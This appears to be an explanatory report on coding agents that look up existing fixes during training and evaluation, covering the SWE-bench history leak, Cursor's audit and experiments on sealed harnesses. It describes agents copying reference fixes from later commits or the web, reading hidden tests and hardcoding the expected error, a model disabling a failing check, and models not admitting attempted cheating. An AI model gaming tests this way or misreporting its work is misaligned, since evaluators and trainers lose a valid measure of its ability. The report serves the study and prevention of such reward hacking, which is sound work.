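# Should AI agents be cut off from existing solutions during training?

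## Why are the answers to training tasks within an agent's reach?

A coding agent is a language model that can use tools, usually a command line and a file editor, to read a software project, change its code and run its tests. Companies train these agents partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, an automatic check scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. The tasks are usually made from bugs that people have already fixed in public software projects.

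Bugs that a public project has already fixed make convenient training tasks, because trainers can use the project's own tests to check whether an agent's fix works. But an agent that can browse the web or read the project's full history may find the published fix and copy it, and the copy will score as highly as original work. Trainers can prevent this with a sealed environment, which has no network access and no project history from after the agent's starting point. The agent then learns without most of the resources that engineers use every day, such as documentation, old bug reports and downloadable packages.

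### From a merged fix to a training task

Software developers keep a project in a repository, which stores the current files and every earlier version of them. Each saved change is called a commit. When a user reports a bug, the report becomes an issue. A developer with a fix proposes it as a pull request, and the maintainers merge it into the project if they accept it.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) used those records to build *SWE-bench*, a test for language models. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests on the code without the fix and with it, and kept the 2,294 tasks where at least one test went from failing to passing.

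For each task, the agent gets the text of the issue and the base commit, the version of the repository from just before the fix. It is not supposed to see the reference fix, which is the change the project's developers merged, or the hidden tests that decide whether it has succeeded. Some of these tests fail on the base commit and pass once the bug is fixed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the others pass both before and after the fix, and check that the agent hasn't broken anything else.

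A published fix is worth finding partly because it shows an agent where to change the code. The average SWE-bench issue is 195 words long and the average codebase has 438,000 lines, while the average reference fix adds or removes about 33 lines. Much of the work is finding where those lines belong.

SWE-bench is a fixed set of tasks for measuring agents, and training tasks are built the same way on a larger scale. For its code model, Meta matched repositories with public records of issues and pull requests (*CWM*, 2025). One repository with a long history yields many tasks, and after adding some public datasets and filtering out unsuitable tasks, Meta had 12,600. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) started from 21,099 candidates in three public collections. Apart from a penalty for malformed output, its reward is 1 if every hidden test passes and 0 if any fails, so an agent that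 retypes the reference fix gets the same reward as it would for working the bug out.

The method also works for longer tasks. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) cut the histories of 140 Python projects into 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests. In the original repositories, the history after each chain's starting point contains the developers' answers to all 20 requests.

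### One bug, three dates

In 2019 somebody reported a bug in jq, a command-line program for processing data, and the project's developers later merged a fix. The bug then became a task in SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks in nine programming languages. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a 2026 audit at the coding-tool company Cursor, describes an agent that received the task as if the bug were new. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed on its machine, but the bug did not appear because the task's builders had set up the machine after the fix came out. The agent inferred that the problem was already solved and went looking for the solution.

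Training tasks built from real bug fixes return the repository to the moment before the fix, but everything around it stays in the present. The reward depends on hidden tests, which require a merged fix, so the answer is always older than the task. When an engineer picks up a new bug, that fix does not exist yet. NIST, the US standards agency, bases its concept of solution contamination on this contrast. It uses the term for cases where an agent solves a task with information that would not be available in the realistic setting the test imitates, such as someone else's fix to the same problem.

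### Where the fix survives

A task is leakable if the agent can reach its reference fix while working on it. The fix can remain in five places, all of which engineers routinely use.

| Where the fix survives | What a working engineer uses the same resource for |
|---|---|
| Later commits in the project's repository | Reading the history to learn when and why a piece of code changed |
| The public web | Documentation, bug reports, other people's accounts of the same error |
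| Newer releases in package registries | Installing the libraries a project needs, and upgrading faulty ones |
| Leftover copies on the machine | Running installed programs and reading the source of installed libraries |
| The model's own memory | Knowing the language, the libraries and their conventions |

Later commits remain in the image, the frozen copy of a disk from which each attempt starts, because of how task builders prepare it. In July 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI analysed the scripts that build the SWE-bench images. A typical script downloads the project with its entire history, then resets the files to the base commit. The reset changes the files in the project folder but leaves the later commits on the disk. In one task from Django, a Python web framework, the history made up 291 of the 330 megabytes specific to that task. In the training images that Liu and colleagues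 used, the project's main branch was typically thousands of commits ahead of the agent's starting point. Cutting off network access doesn't remove these commits, since they are already on the disk.

Epoch AI thought a model should have the history from before the base commit, "like a human developer would". Simon Willison, a programmer who has written a guide to working with agents, recommends starting a session by asking the agent to look at recent changes, which quickly gives it the context for the work. This earlier history usually doesn't contain the answer, but *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) points out an exception. When a bug is a regression, meaning that a change broke something that used to work, an older commit may already contain the answer. The same study includes a clearer case, from a Go package that strips dangerous code out of web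 pages. The researchers had left the full history in place, and before editing anything the agent searched it for the number of the bug report and read the commit that came up.

No such line can be drawn on the public web. Liu and colleagues list the merged pull request, the corrected file on a code-hosting site and mirrors of the benchmark as places where an agent can find the answer. In one of the runs that Jain audited, an agent came across a mirror page that displayed both the hidden tests and the reference fix. But engineers also find existing fixes on the web all the time, as one did in the Epoch AI project. The engineer wanted to stop pip, the program that installs Python packages, from keeping copies of its downloads, and turned on the documented setting. Some of the images then failed to build. The error message led the engineer to a GitHub issue from 2018, whose fix had gone into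 version 19 of pip, but some of the old tasks ran on version 10. Comments from 2016 supplied a workaround, which was to give the setting the value that should mean the opposite. The engineer found all this on GitHub, which also hosts the reference fixes for SWE-bench.

Package registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, are public services from which developers install released software. All 12 SWE-bench projects are popular packages on PyPI. Once a release includes a fix, anyone who installs the current version has the corrected code on disk. *Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts package downloads as one way to reach the upstream project, the public original from which a task's repository was copied. But an agent without a registry may be unable to install what a project needs, and sometimes a newer release is the correct answer. In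 *VulnBump* (2026), a project depends on a package with a known security hole, and the agent must switch to a safe version without breaking the build. In one arm of the experiment, the agent gets no hint about which version is safe. If the task came instead from the faulty package's own repository, downloading that same safe version would give the agent the reference fix.

Leftover copies are the hardest to list in advance. Ludwig and colleagues put them in a catch-all category that covers agents searching the file system or a package installer's stored downloads for newer versions of the code. The jq program on the agent's machine was a mild case because it revealed only that a fix existed. But reading a library's installed source is a normal way to find out how a function actually behaves.

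Cutting an agent off from existing solutions doesn't remove the ones the model has memorized. In 2023 Jimenez and colleagues compared scores on pull requests from before and after the start of that year. They found little difference for most models and concluded that models were unlikely to "cheat" by writing out a more recent version of the code. But the best model at the time solved only about 2% of the tasks, so memory could have added little to the scores. By February 2026 OpenAI had evidence to the contrary. It had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 that software engineers had checked for fairness. Each model could reproduce the reference fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks. In another case, GPT-5.2 was working on a Django bug whose hidden tests required a parameter that the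 issue didn't ask for. It recalled in its reasoning that the parameter was added around version 4.1, which an experienced Django developer would also know.

The vulnerability study describes web search and repository history as two routes to the same solutions, and found that disabling only one is not enough to cut off access.

### The SWE-bench leak of 2025

Epoch AI's engineer had noticed while shrinking the images in July 2025 that the later commits were probably still recoverable. The engineer warned in a post that a "sophisticated cheating model" could in theory use them, but thought this was unlikely to be a problem with the models of the time.

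In September 2025, researchers at Meta reported on SWE-bench's public issue tracker that agents working on SWE-bench Verified had searched the repository, found commits from after the base commit and read the fix there. One agent, repairing version 5.2.4 of the Python testing tool pytest, noted that later versions had already fixed the bug and that it needed to apply the same change.

Members of the SWE-bench team replied that this was an ordinary bug. Their code was already meant to hide later history, and they had believed that it worked. They had read a large number of trajectories, the full records of what an agent thought and did on each attempt, without catching the problem. They said they had missed it because only recent models had begun to exploit the gap, and only in a small fraction of runs. One member suggested that the habit might come from reward hacking in training, where a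 model earns a high reward without doing the intended task.

The evidence for the "small fraction" was weak. A comment in the discussion described the search as quick and preliminary, and there was not yet an automatic way to check old trajectories. Later audits, which covered newer models and other benchmarks, found far more copying.

The team fixed this with pull request 471 in the SWE-bench repository, which removed the later history from the images, and did more cleaning in pull request 533 in early 2026. In November 2025, team member John Yang also wrote a post on the SWE-bench blog about detecting cheating by looking at how similar agents' solutions are to the reference fixes.

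Verified has been clean since, at least for anyone who downloads the new images. Cursor had copied the images before the repair and was still running agents on those copies in 2026. The tasks in other languages took longer to fix. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports that the code that built the Multilingual images removed later commits only from Python projects. In the other projects, it deleted the link to the online original but left the local history intact, so an agent could find the matching commit from the pull request number in the task description. SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from a different team, had the same fault. According to *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), its public images exposed the fix to any agent that looked through the history during ordinary exploration. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues still found the later commits in the Pro images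 and in most of the collections they used for training.

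## When is looking up an existing fix research, and when is it cheating?

When an agent set out to backport a later fix to pytest 5.2.4, Meta's researchers reported this as a loophole. But developers who maintain old releases do the same thing as part of their job, and some projects accept only backported fixes for those releases.

### Jobs where the published fix is the right answer

*Reporting issues*, a guide in the documentation for the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), asks anyone who finds a bug to first search the internet and the kernel mailing list archives, since reporting a known problem again usually wastes everyone's time. Users who have worked out which part of the kernel is at fault should then search that part's archives thoroughly.

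Next, the user installs the latest mainline kernel, where the main development happens, and checks whether the bug is still there. Many computers run an old or heavily modified vendor kernel, and the mainline developers may have fixed the bug months or years ago. If the bug is gone, a user who needs the fix in an older series should search mainline's history for the commit that fixed it. The commit message may show whether anyone plans to backport the fix, meaning apply it to the older series. If nobody has considered that, the user asks the people who handled the change.

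The user searches the web for other people's reports, installs a newer release and reads commits made after the version with the bug. An auditor of coding agents would flag most of these steps.

The rules are even stricter for "stable" kernels, the older series that receive only important repairs. The Linux kernel documentation's *Everything you ever wanted to know about Linux -stable releases* allows a patch only if mainline already has it or an equivalent, so a developer with an original fix must get it into mainline first. Anyone submitting a backport must name the mainline commit in the description, and must document and justify any changes from it.

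Copying a patch well also takes skill. In *Backporting and conflict resolution*, the kernel's guide to this work, Nossum asks developers to understand each part of a patch before they adapt it, and to review the result as strictly as new code. He describes two patches to the kernel's system call code. The first saved a register, a small store inside the processor, and restored it later. The second used that register in between. A developer could copy the second patch alone without a conflict or compile error, and the kernel would then overwrite a register it had never saved. A developer writing on Oracle's blog considers backporting anything non-trivial "a completely separate skill from development".

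These rules show that lookup, meaning finding and using an existing fix instead of deriving one, is sometimes the whole assignment. They come from one project, so they don't show how often engineers elsewhere look up fixes.

### Where researchers draw the line

Researchers who want to count cheating have to define it first, and their definitions conflict.

Ludwig and colleagues want the agent to write its solution independently. They had three language models read each trajectory and vote on whether the agent had used an exploit. The judges' instructions allow the agent to read the base commit and its ancestors. Reading an upstream issue or downloading the project as a package counts as an exploit, even if the agent only wants to check its own solution. The agent may wonder in its reasoning what the upstream code looks like, but writing remembered code into a file is also an exploit.

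This definition is detailed but still hard to apply. Two members of the team labelled 400 trajectories by hand, and the judges agreed with them 87.8% of the time on whether the agent had attempted an exploit. Agreement on whether the attempt had helped fell to 70% in runs that had no network access and no instruction against lookup. The three judges also disagreed with one another most in runs without network access, where they had to distinguish ordinary work on local files from a search for the answer and guess whether code came from memory.

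*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) treats recalling a fix from memory as honest, because the model had the knowledge before the run began. It also accepts a command that lists the commits on every branch, because engineers use it routinely and any later commits it turns up are not its direct target. Ludwig and colleagues give their judges the same command as an example of cheating, so a trajectory could count as honest in one study and cheating in the other.

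Gui grades other kinds of access by how far they depart from what an engineer could legitimately reach. Looking through later commits for the upstream fix gets the lowest severity grade. Digging through the version control system's raw storage for commits that no branch points to is worse, and searching the whole disk or probing the edges of the sandbox, the closed-off machine where the agent runs, is worst. The grades don't depend on how much the access helps the agent. Trying to fetch the fix directly from the upstream project is graded low because the commands are common in ordinary work, while a fruitless search of the disk is graded critical.

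Whether looking something up is cheating depends heavily on the task. In one of Gui's tasks, models had to repair the build system of FFmpeg, a video-processing program, and every model inspected the packages installed on the machine. Gui's scheme marks this as critical, but Gui concluded that it was ordinary engineering, since nobody can repair a build without looking at the packages it depends on.

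Jain, at Cursor, thinks the purpose of the test determines whether broad access is acceptable. It may be part of the task if the test measures how well an agent uses the surroundings of a real codebase, but it becomes a problem when it changes what the score means.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 20 machine-learning papers and asked them to write, from scratch, code that reproduces the results. The agents could browse the web, but each paper had a blacklist that included the original researchers' code and any other replication online. Using that code counted as cheating because the benchmark was meant to measure whether agents could program and run complex experiments themselves. In earlier work that tested whether agents could use existing research code, using it was the task.

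To enforce the blacklist, the team searched the agents' logs for the forbidden addresses, reviewed the matches by hand, and set the scores of 10 of the 646 runs to zero. The search could find only addresses on the list, so 10 is a minimum.

Researchers at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, define cheating in an evaluation as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it actually works, in a way that makes the measurement invalid. This covers solution contamination, and also grader gaming, where a model satisfies the automatic scoring without solving the problem. In one of CAISI's examples, OpenAI's o4-mini had to repair a bug that made a check in the code fail, and it disabled the check instead.

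| Researchers | What they accept | What they count as cheating | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ludwig and colleagues | History up to the base commit; speculation about upstream code | Upstream issues, fixes and packages; later commits; code written from memory | Whether the agent worked independently |
| Gui | Memory; routine browsing of the full history | Seeking the fix in later commits, raw storage or the rest of the disk | What an engineer could legitimately reach |
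| Jain | Any access that fits the purpose of the test | Access that changes what the score means | What the score should measure |
| Starace and colleagues | The web, with no limit on computing power | The original researchers' code and other replications | Which skill the benchmark covers |
| CAISI | What the evaluator intended and the real setting would offer | Exploiting a gap between the task's purpose and its construction | The evaluator's intent |

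### Five tests, and where each one fails

The definitions above and the kernel's rules suggest five questions to ask about a lookup:

1. **Availability.** Could the person whose work the task imitates have had this information?
2. **Permission.** Did the instructions forbid it?
3. **Meaning.** Does it change what the score means?
4. **Disclosure.** Did the agent name its source?
5. **Quality.** Is the result correct, and does the licence of any copied code permit its use?

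The availability test fails when nobody has decided which developer the task imitates. A jq maintainer who worked on the 2019 bug that year had no fix to find, but someone maintaining an old version of jq today would be foolish to write a new fix without checking for the existing one. Both would start from the same code and bug report, which are all the agent receives. The same problem arises when the agent recalls a fix from memory. A developer working before the fix could not have known about the Django parameter that GPT-5.2 recalled, but one working today could.

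In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says a model cheats when it reaches its goal through an action that is outside the task's scope or that the rules explicitly disallow. But rules can be too loose or too strict, and CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* gives an example of each from the centre's own prompts. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, CAISI had not told models that they couldn't look up published solutions. On CVE-Bench, where the agent must exploit a known security hole, it had told them to use only the information and files provided. That ruled out downloading the target's source code, which human security researchers often do and CAISI's staff thought reasonable for a model, so a model that obeyed the rule would have worked at a disadvantage. The new rule allows the agent to inspect the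 source code but not to look up exploits or detailed analyses of the security hole.

Jain's question about what the score means can be answered only if someone has decided what the benchmark measures. The documentation for SWE-bench Verified didn't specify a preferred setting for internet access, and CAISI learned only by reading other evaluators' transcripts that they ran the benchmark without access while CAISI ran it with access. The agent is in a worse position, since it usually can't see the evaluator's purpose. Outside testing and training, there is no score to distort, and a company whose agent finds a good fix online gets a repaired program.

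Disclosure works well in the kernel, where a reviewer can look up the named commit and compare the two patches. It works less well if the only evidence is an agent's own account. After cybersecurity tasks, AISI asked models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some admitted the action but described it as allowed, which AISI thinks may have been a genuine misunderstanding. A full confession lets the evaluator throw the run out, but it doesn't make the score valid. The usual coding benchmarks don't reward disclosure, because they score code by running hidden tests, and a note about where the code came from doesn't affect the result.

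The quality test is the least effective check against copying on these benchmarks, because a faithful copy of the reference fix always passes. It is better at catching a backport that breaks the older version, or code written only to satisfy particular tests. The licence matters mostly when code moves between projects. A fix taken from a project's new release to its old one usually stays under the same licence, but a fix copied from another project may bring conditions, such as a duty to publish the source code of any software that includes it. Hidden tests can't detect those conditions.

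### Four cases

| Case | Availability | Permission | Meaning | Disclosure | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backporting a fix to an old release | Passes | Passes, since it is the assignment | Passes if the score is for backporting | The kernel's developers require it | Passes after review and testing |
| Reading documentation | Passes | Usually passes | Usually passes | Matters little unless the agent copies code | Depends on the code that the agent writes |
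| Installing a newer release of the package under repair | Fails for its maintainer, passes for a later user | Often unclear | Fails if the agent copies the fix | Helps a reviewer, but doesn't rescue the score | A faithful copy usually passes |
| Opening a page that shows the hidden tests | Fails | Often unclear | Fails | Only helps the evaluator discard the run | Fails if the agent writes code just for those tests |

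#### Backporting a fix to an old release

A backport passes all five tests when the task is to backport something. The pytest agent did much the same work, moving a change from a newer version to an older one, but its assignment was different. SWE-bench presents the bug as unsolved and gives credit for solving it, so backporting the fix fails the availability and meaning tests.

Backporting could be a fair training task. The agent would be given the fix and scored on whether it adapted the fix correctly to the older release. Nossum describes how adapting a fix can go wrong. If developers have moved repeated code into a shared function since the old release, a fix to that function may have to go into several places in the old code. Hidden tests could check all of them, and an agent that patched only one would fail.

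#### Reading documentation

Almost everyone accepts that agents may read documentation. CAISI saw agents consult manuals and "cheat sheets" during cybersecurity tasks and counts this as legitimate internet use. However, it now runs coding tests fully offline, because it judged that the risk of contamination in those tests was greater than the benefit of internet access. For cybersecurity tests, it allows package installation and a list of approved sites.

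Documentation is hard to separate from the record of how developers fixed things. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's account of training a family of models, describes an agent that, while repairing a bug in Django, read the history of the bug's ticket to see which fix the developers had applied. The ticket held only a description and some discussion while the bug was open, but after the developers closed it, the page led to the fix. Xiaomi calls this solution leakage, which is close to what CAISI calls solution contamination.

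A rule against this can easily forbid too much. Ludwig and colleagues tell agents not to try to access external "solutions, hints or information in any way". Read literally, that rules out a language manual. Their list of forbidden actions is narrower, but it includes any access to the upstream repository, where many projects also keep their documentation.

#### Installing a newer release of the package under repair

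An engineer might install a newer release of a faulty package for at least three reasons. One is to find out whether the bug still exists, which kernel developers want people to do. Another is that upgrading is the solution, as it is for the vulnerable packages in *VulnBump*. A third is to copy the repair from the corrected source, as an agent in *MiMo-V2.6* did when it was supposed to be fixing pytest itself.

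CAISI caught o3 doing the same on SWE-bench Verified and classed it as solution contamination. CAISI had deliberately left internet access on so that agents could install the packages their tasks needed. The problem was that o3 used that access to get a newer release, which would not yet exist for the maintainer whose work the task imitates.

The two reasons are therefore innocent only for a user of the package. When an agent is doing the maintainer's job, even a quick check of the newer release reveals that someone has fixed the bug, as the agent working on jq discovered. The check also leaves the corrected source on the disk, where the agent can open it later. An evaluator who wants to measure debugging should disallow newer releases of that package and decide separately about the rest of the registry.

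#### Opening a page that shows the hidden tests

Developers often work from tests written in advance, which is fine because those tests are part of the assignment. Hidden tests are meant to check the work afterwards, but one agent in Jain's audit obtained the hidden test files and wrote the exact error message they expected into its code. Reiter, in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*, observes that no developer, tester or company he has worked with would bypass unit tests, because they value the tests as a way to produce better software. An agent that needs only a passing score does not have that reason to care about the quality of the software.

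A more careful agent could read the hidden tests and then write a sound, general repair. The repair would be good, and reading the tests might even be permitted if nobody had mentioned them. But the agent's score would still not be a valid measure of its debugging ability, since the tests may reveal requirements that the bug report left out. This is true even if the agent found the tests by accident while searching for an error message. Neither CAISI nor AISI makes bad intent a condition of cheating.

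### Should the instructions decide?

There is a good case for judging agents by their instructions alone. An agent can't know rules the evaluator left unstated, and it seems unfair to call something cheating if nobody ruled it out. The standard prompt in Ludwig and colleagues' experiment neither allows nor forbids looking up solutions. An agent could follow every word of it, read an upstream issue to understand the bug, and still be counted as using an exploit. The reasoning quoted in *MiMo-V2.6* doesn't look furtive. The agent repairing pytest proposes to check the changelog or GitHub for a more recent fix, as a sensible pytest user would.

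Explicit rules also make comparisons fairer. CAISI warns that if some models are more likely than others to exploit an ambiguous rule, the results partly measure that tendency. It recommends that prompts state every rule evaluators intend to enforce, and no others.

NIST's researchers focus on whether the result is valid. They don't define cheating only as breaking an explicit rule, or ask whether the model understood that it was doing something unintended. If an agent copied the fix, its score doesn't show how well it can repair a new bug, whatever the prompt allowed. Counting the run as a success also penalises a model that guessed the evaluator's intent and didn't copy.

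Instructions can't be complete. Ludwig and colleagues list several kinds of forbidden access, then ban any other loophole because they can't foresee them all. A prompt that spelled out every limit would mostly test whether the agent can follow a checklist. Ordinary users don't write such prompts, and they expect a competent engineer to work out the obvious limits.

The argument is easier to settle if evaluators judge blame and credit separately. Instructions are a good guide to blame. If the prompt didn't mention looking up fixes, an agent that looked one up broke no rule, and an evaluator shouldn't call it disobedient. Credit depends on what the score is for, so the same run should get none if the purpose was to measure debugging.

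In training, the more urgent question is whether to reward the lookup. If a task is meant to teach debugging and the trainer rewards looking up the fix, the agent becomes more likely to look up fixes, whether or not the prompt allowed it. If the prompt forbade it, the agent also becomes more likely to ignore instructions.

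## How much of a coding agent's score comes from looking up the fix?

In studies from 2026, blocking a coding agent's access to known fixes usually lowered its score by less than 15 points. Yet when researchers read the agents' trajectories, they found that agents had used a known fix in as many as four out of five passing runs. The two figures probably differ so much because agents often copy fixes they could have worked out for themselves.

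### Cursor's audit

Jain's audit at Cursor covered 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting. For each attempt, an auditing agent read the bug description and the record of Opus's steps, then decided whether Opus had retrieved the known answer. The auditor could not see whether the attempt had passed, so the result could not influence its verdict.

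Of the runs that passed, 63% had retrieved the fix instead of deriving it. In 57% of all 731 trajectories, Opus found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it searched the repository's history for the later commit that fixed the bug and copied the patch.

Cursor then repeated the benchmark in a stricter harness. Before the agent started, the harness replaced the project's history with a single commit and restored the original only for scoring. It also blocked all network access except to an allow-list of package registries.

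| Model and reasoning setting | SWE-bench Pro, standard → strict | SWE-bench Multilingual, standard → strict |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 87.1% → 73.0% | 91.16% → 82.03% |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% → 54.0% | 79.15% → 71.60% |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | Fell by less than 1 point | 76.33% → 76.06% |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | Not reported | 79.00% → 75.20% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | Not reported | 77.80% → 74.40% |

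Cursor tested 18 combinations of model and reasoning setting on SWE-bench Multilingual, and all of them scored lower in the strict harness than in the standard one. Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, dropped from ninth place to last. Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank from 14.8 points to 6.0, so more than half of the apparent progress between those two versions disappeared.

Jain concludes that newer, more sophisticated models copy much more often than older ones. OpenAI's GPT models didn't follow that pattern and lost between 1.1 and 3.8 points on Multilingual. Opus 4.8 lost 9.1 and 8.2 points at its two highest reasoning settings, but between 3.8 and 5.2 points at the three lower ones.

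Even the strict harness can't remove every clue. In the 2019 task, for example, the copy of jq that tipped off an agent would still have been on the machine.

### Why the score falls by less than the amount of copying

If Opus 4.8 passed 87.1% of tasks and 63% of those passes used a retrieved fix, then about 55 of every 100 runs passed using one. The strict harness lowered the score by only 14 points. If it affected only those 55 runs, Opus would still have solved about 41 of them, or three in four, without the fix.

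This is a rough estimate, but Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, found something similar by looking at individual tasks. While repairing the benchmark, they found that a frontier model had copied the reference fix verbatim from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of those tasks, about two thirds.

Opus 4.6 is a more extreme case. According to ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026), Datacurve, the company behind the coding benchmark DeepSWE, also audited runs on SWE-bench Pro and found that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had each read the fix from the project's history in more than 12% of the runs it reviewed. Yet Opus 4.6 lost less than one point in Cursor's strict harness. The two companies used different runs, so the comparison is loose, but a model can evidently copy fairly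 often and gain almost nothing.

The drop in score when agents can't look up the fix matters most for comparing them on a leaderboard. Trainers have more reason to worry about how much agents copy, because a copied fix earns the full reward even when the agent could have solved the problem without it.

### Separating copying from the network

Cursor's strict harness removed the fix and most of the web at the same time, so some of the drop in score could come from losing documentation. Ludwig and colleagues at NVIDIA ran an experiment that helps separate the two effects.

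The team tested three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from DeepSeek, Zhipu (the GLM series) and Alibaba (the Qwen series). Each model attempted the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual and the 113 tasks of DeepSWE three times under each of four conditions. Network access was either on or off, and the prompt was either the harness's standard one or a longer version that also required an original solution. The longer prompt forbade the sources that the judges count as exploits, including the model's own memory of the code. It warned that the team would discard the work of any agent that looked for outside help, even if the solution was correct. The team had removed later commits from the repositories in all four conditions.

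The panel of three judge models then sorted the trajectories. The attempt rate is the share of runs in which the agent tried at least once to get an existing solution. The success rate is the share in which it got one, or a useful hint, and this plausibly helped. The last column gives the share in which an exploit succeeded and the agent's code also passed the hidden tests. All of these are shares of all runs, including the failures.

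| Model | Prompt | Network | Resolve rate (%) | Attempt (%) | Success (%) | Resolved with exploit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Standard | On | 80.6 | 60.7 | 43.8 | 35.7 |
| | Standard | Off | 71.2 | 58.7 | 25.2 | 15.2 |
| | Original solution | On | 73.4 | 14.2 | 6.0 | 2.9 |
| | Original solution | Off | 73.1 | 13.7 | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Standard | On | 87.7 | 84.7 | 71.2 | 63.9 |
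| | Standard | Off | 75.1 | 83.3 | 23.9 | 18.6 |
| | Original solution | On | 75.3 | 9.8 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| | Original solution | Off | 75.0 | 9.4 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Standard | On | 89.6 | 90.1 | 79.2 | 72.1 |
| | Standard | Off | 76.9 | 91.0 | 34.0 | 26.3 |
| | Original solution | On | 76.9 | 13.8 | 8.9 | 5.7 |
| | Original solution | Off | 79.0 | 13.2 | 8.7 | 6.6 |

On SWE-bench Multilingual, with the standard prompt and the network on, Qwen passed 89.6% of its runs and used an exploit in 72.1% of all runs, so about four in five of its passes involved an exploit. A little under half of DeepSeek's passes did. The pass rates are for a single attempt.

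Turning off the network barely changed how often the agents tried to look up the fix; attempt rates stayed between 58.7% and 91.0%. Agents still tried to reach the upstream project in a quarter of DeepSeek's runs and well over half of the other two models' runs, but none of those attempts worked. They also searched the local history more often, but never succeeded because it no longer contained the fix.

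The models could still use code they had memorized. The judges decided that recalled code had helped in 13% to 21% of runs with the network on, and in 23% to 34% with it off. Almost all of the successful exploits in the "off" rows are therefore recall, which sealing an environment can't prevent.

The agents tried just as persistently on DeepSWE, with attempt rates of 55.5% to 89.1% under the standard prompt, but at most 7.7% of runs used an exploit and passed. DeepSWE's tasks are original, so the agents had much less to find.

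The four conditions let us compare the effect of network access when copying was allowed and when it was forbidden. Each number below is the resolve rate with the network on minus the rate with it off.

| Benchmark and model | Standard prompt | Original-solution prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual, DeepSeek | +9.4 | +0.3 |
| Multilingual, GLM | +12.6 | +0.3 |
| Multilingual, Qwen | +12.7 | −2.1 |
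| DeepSWE, DeepSeek | +4.4 | −0.3 |
| DeepSWE, GLM | +1.5 | −5.0 |
| DeepSWE, Qwen | +4.4 | +1.2 |

On Multilingual, network access raised scores by 9 to 13 points when agents could use it to copy fixes, but by almost nothing when a stricter prompt told them not to. Using the stricter prompt and disconnecting the network also led to nearly the same score. GLM, for example, resolved 75.1% with only the network off, 75.3% with only the stricter prompt, and 75.0% with both. If the network had mostly helped by giving agents access to documentation, those with the stricter prompt should have kept some of that benefit.

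That is good evidence that nearly all of the gap on Multilingual came from copying. It is weaker evidence that documentation doesn't help, because the stricter prompt, read literally, ruled out manuals too. The experiment had no condition that ruled out only the fix.

The prompt did little harm by itself. With the network off, it changed resolve rates on Multilingual by between −0.1 and +2.1 points, and all three models did slightly better with it on DeepSWE. But with the network on, GLM's score on DeepSWE fell by 5.6 points with the prompt, and Qwen's fell by 2.3. GLM's drop is larger than expected from the judges' counts of successful copying on that benchmark. Chance may explain some of this, since DeepSWE has only 113 tasks.

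### What else can change the gap

Blocking access can lower a score for reasons unrelated to copying. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) banned web access during its tests but acknowledged that some bug reports contain links or images that the agent needs in order to understand the problem. It also banned the usual commands for reading a project's history. When it couldn't disable these commands in an agent's settings, it marked any passing run that had used one as a failure, even if the agent had used it only to find out why a line existed.

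*Claw-SWE-Bench* gives a cleaner measurement because it removed only the commits made after the base commit. It compared eight models on the 300 Multilingual tasks before and after this change, and none scored higher afterwards. Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. The change left documentation and packages in place, so losing them can't explain the drops.

However, Opus 4.7 lost only 1.6 to 5.1 points in Cursor's strict harness, which blocked the web as well as the history. The gap may differ a lot between harnesses.

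#### Chance

An agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, even when nothing has changed. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) measured how often this happens. On 45 of the hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 13% of results switched between pass and fail in a typical rerun. On a larger set of 445 tasks, 6% to 8% switched for the model they tested most thoroughly. Most of the switches cancel out, but Liu and Han calculated that comparing single runs on 445 tasks can reliably detect only differences of about 5 points or more.

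The GPT models' gaps in Cursor's audit are all below that, so none means much alone. All 18 combinations moved in the same direction, which is more convincing.

Dan and colleagues describe SWE-bench Pro Verified, a separate repair of the benchmark. When its developers blocked the leaks and ran a model again, 186 results went from pass to fail and only 15 went from fail to pass. Ordinary variation between runs would have produced much more even numbers.

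#### Unfair tests

Copying is sometimes the only realistic way to pass. If the hidden tests require something the bug report never mentions, a sensible solution will fail but a copy of the reference fix will pass.

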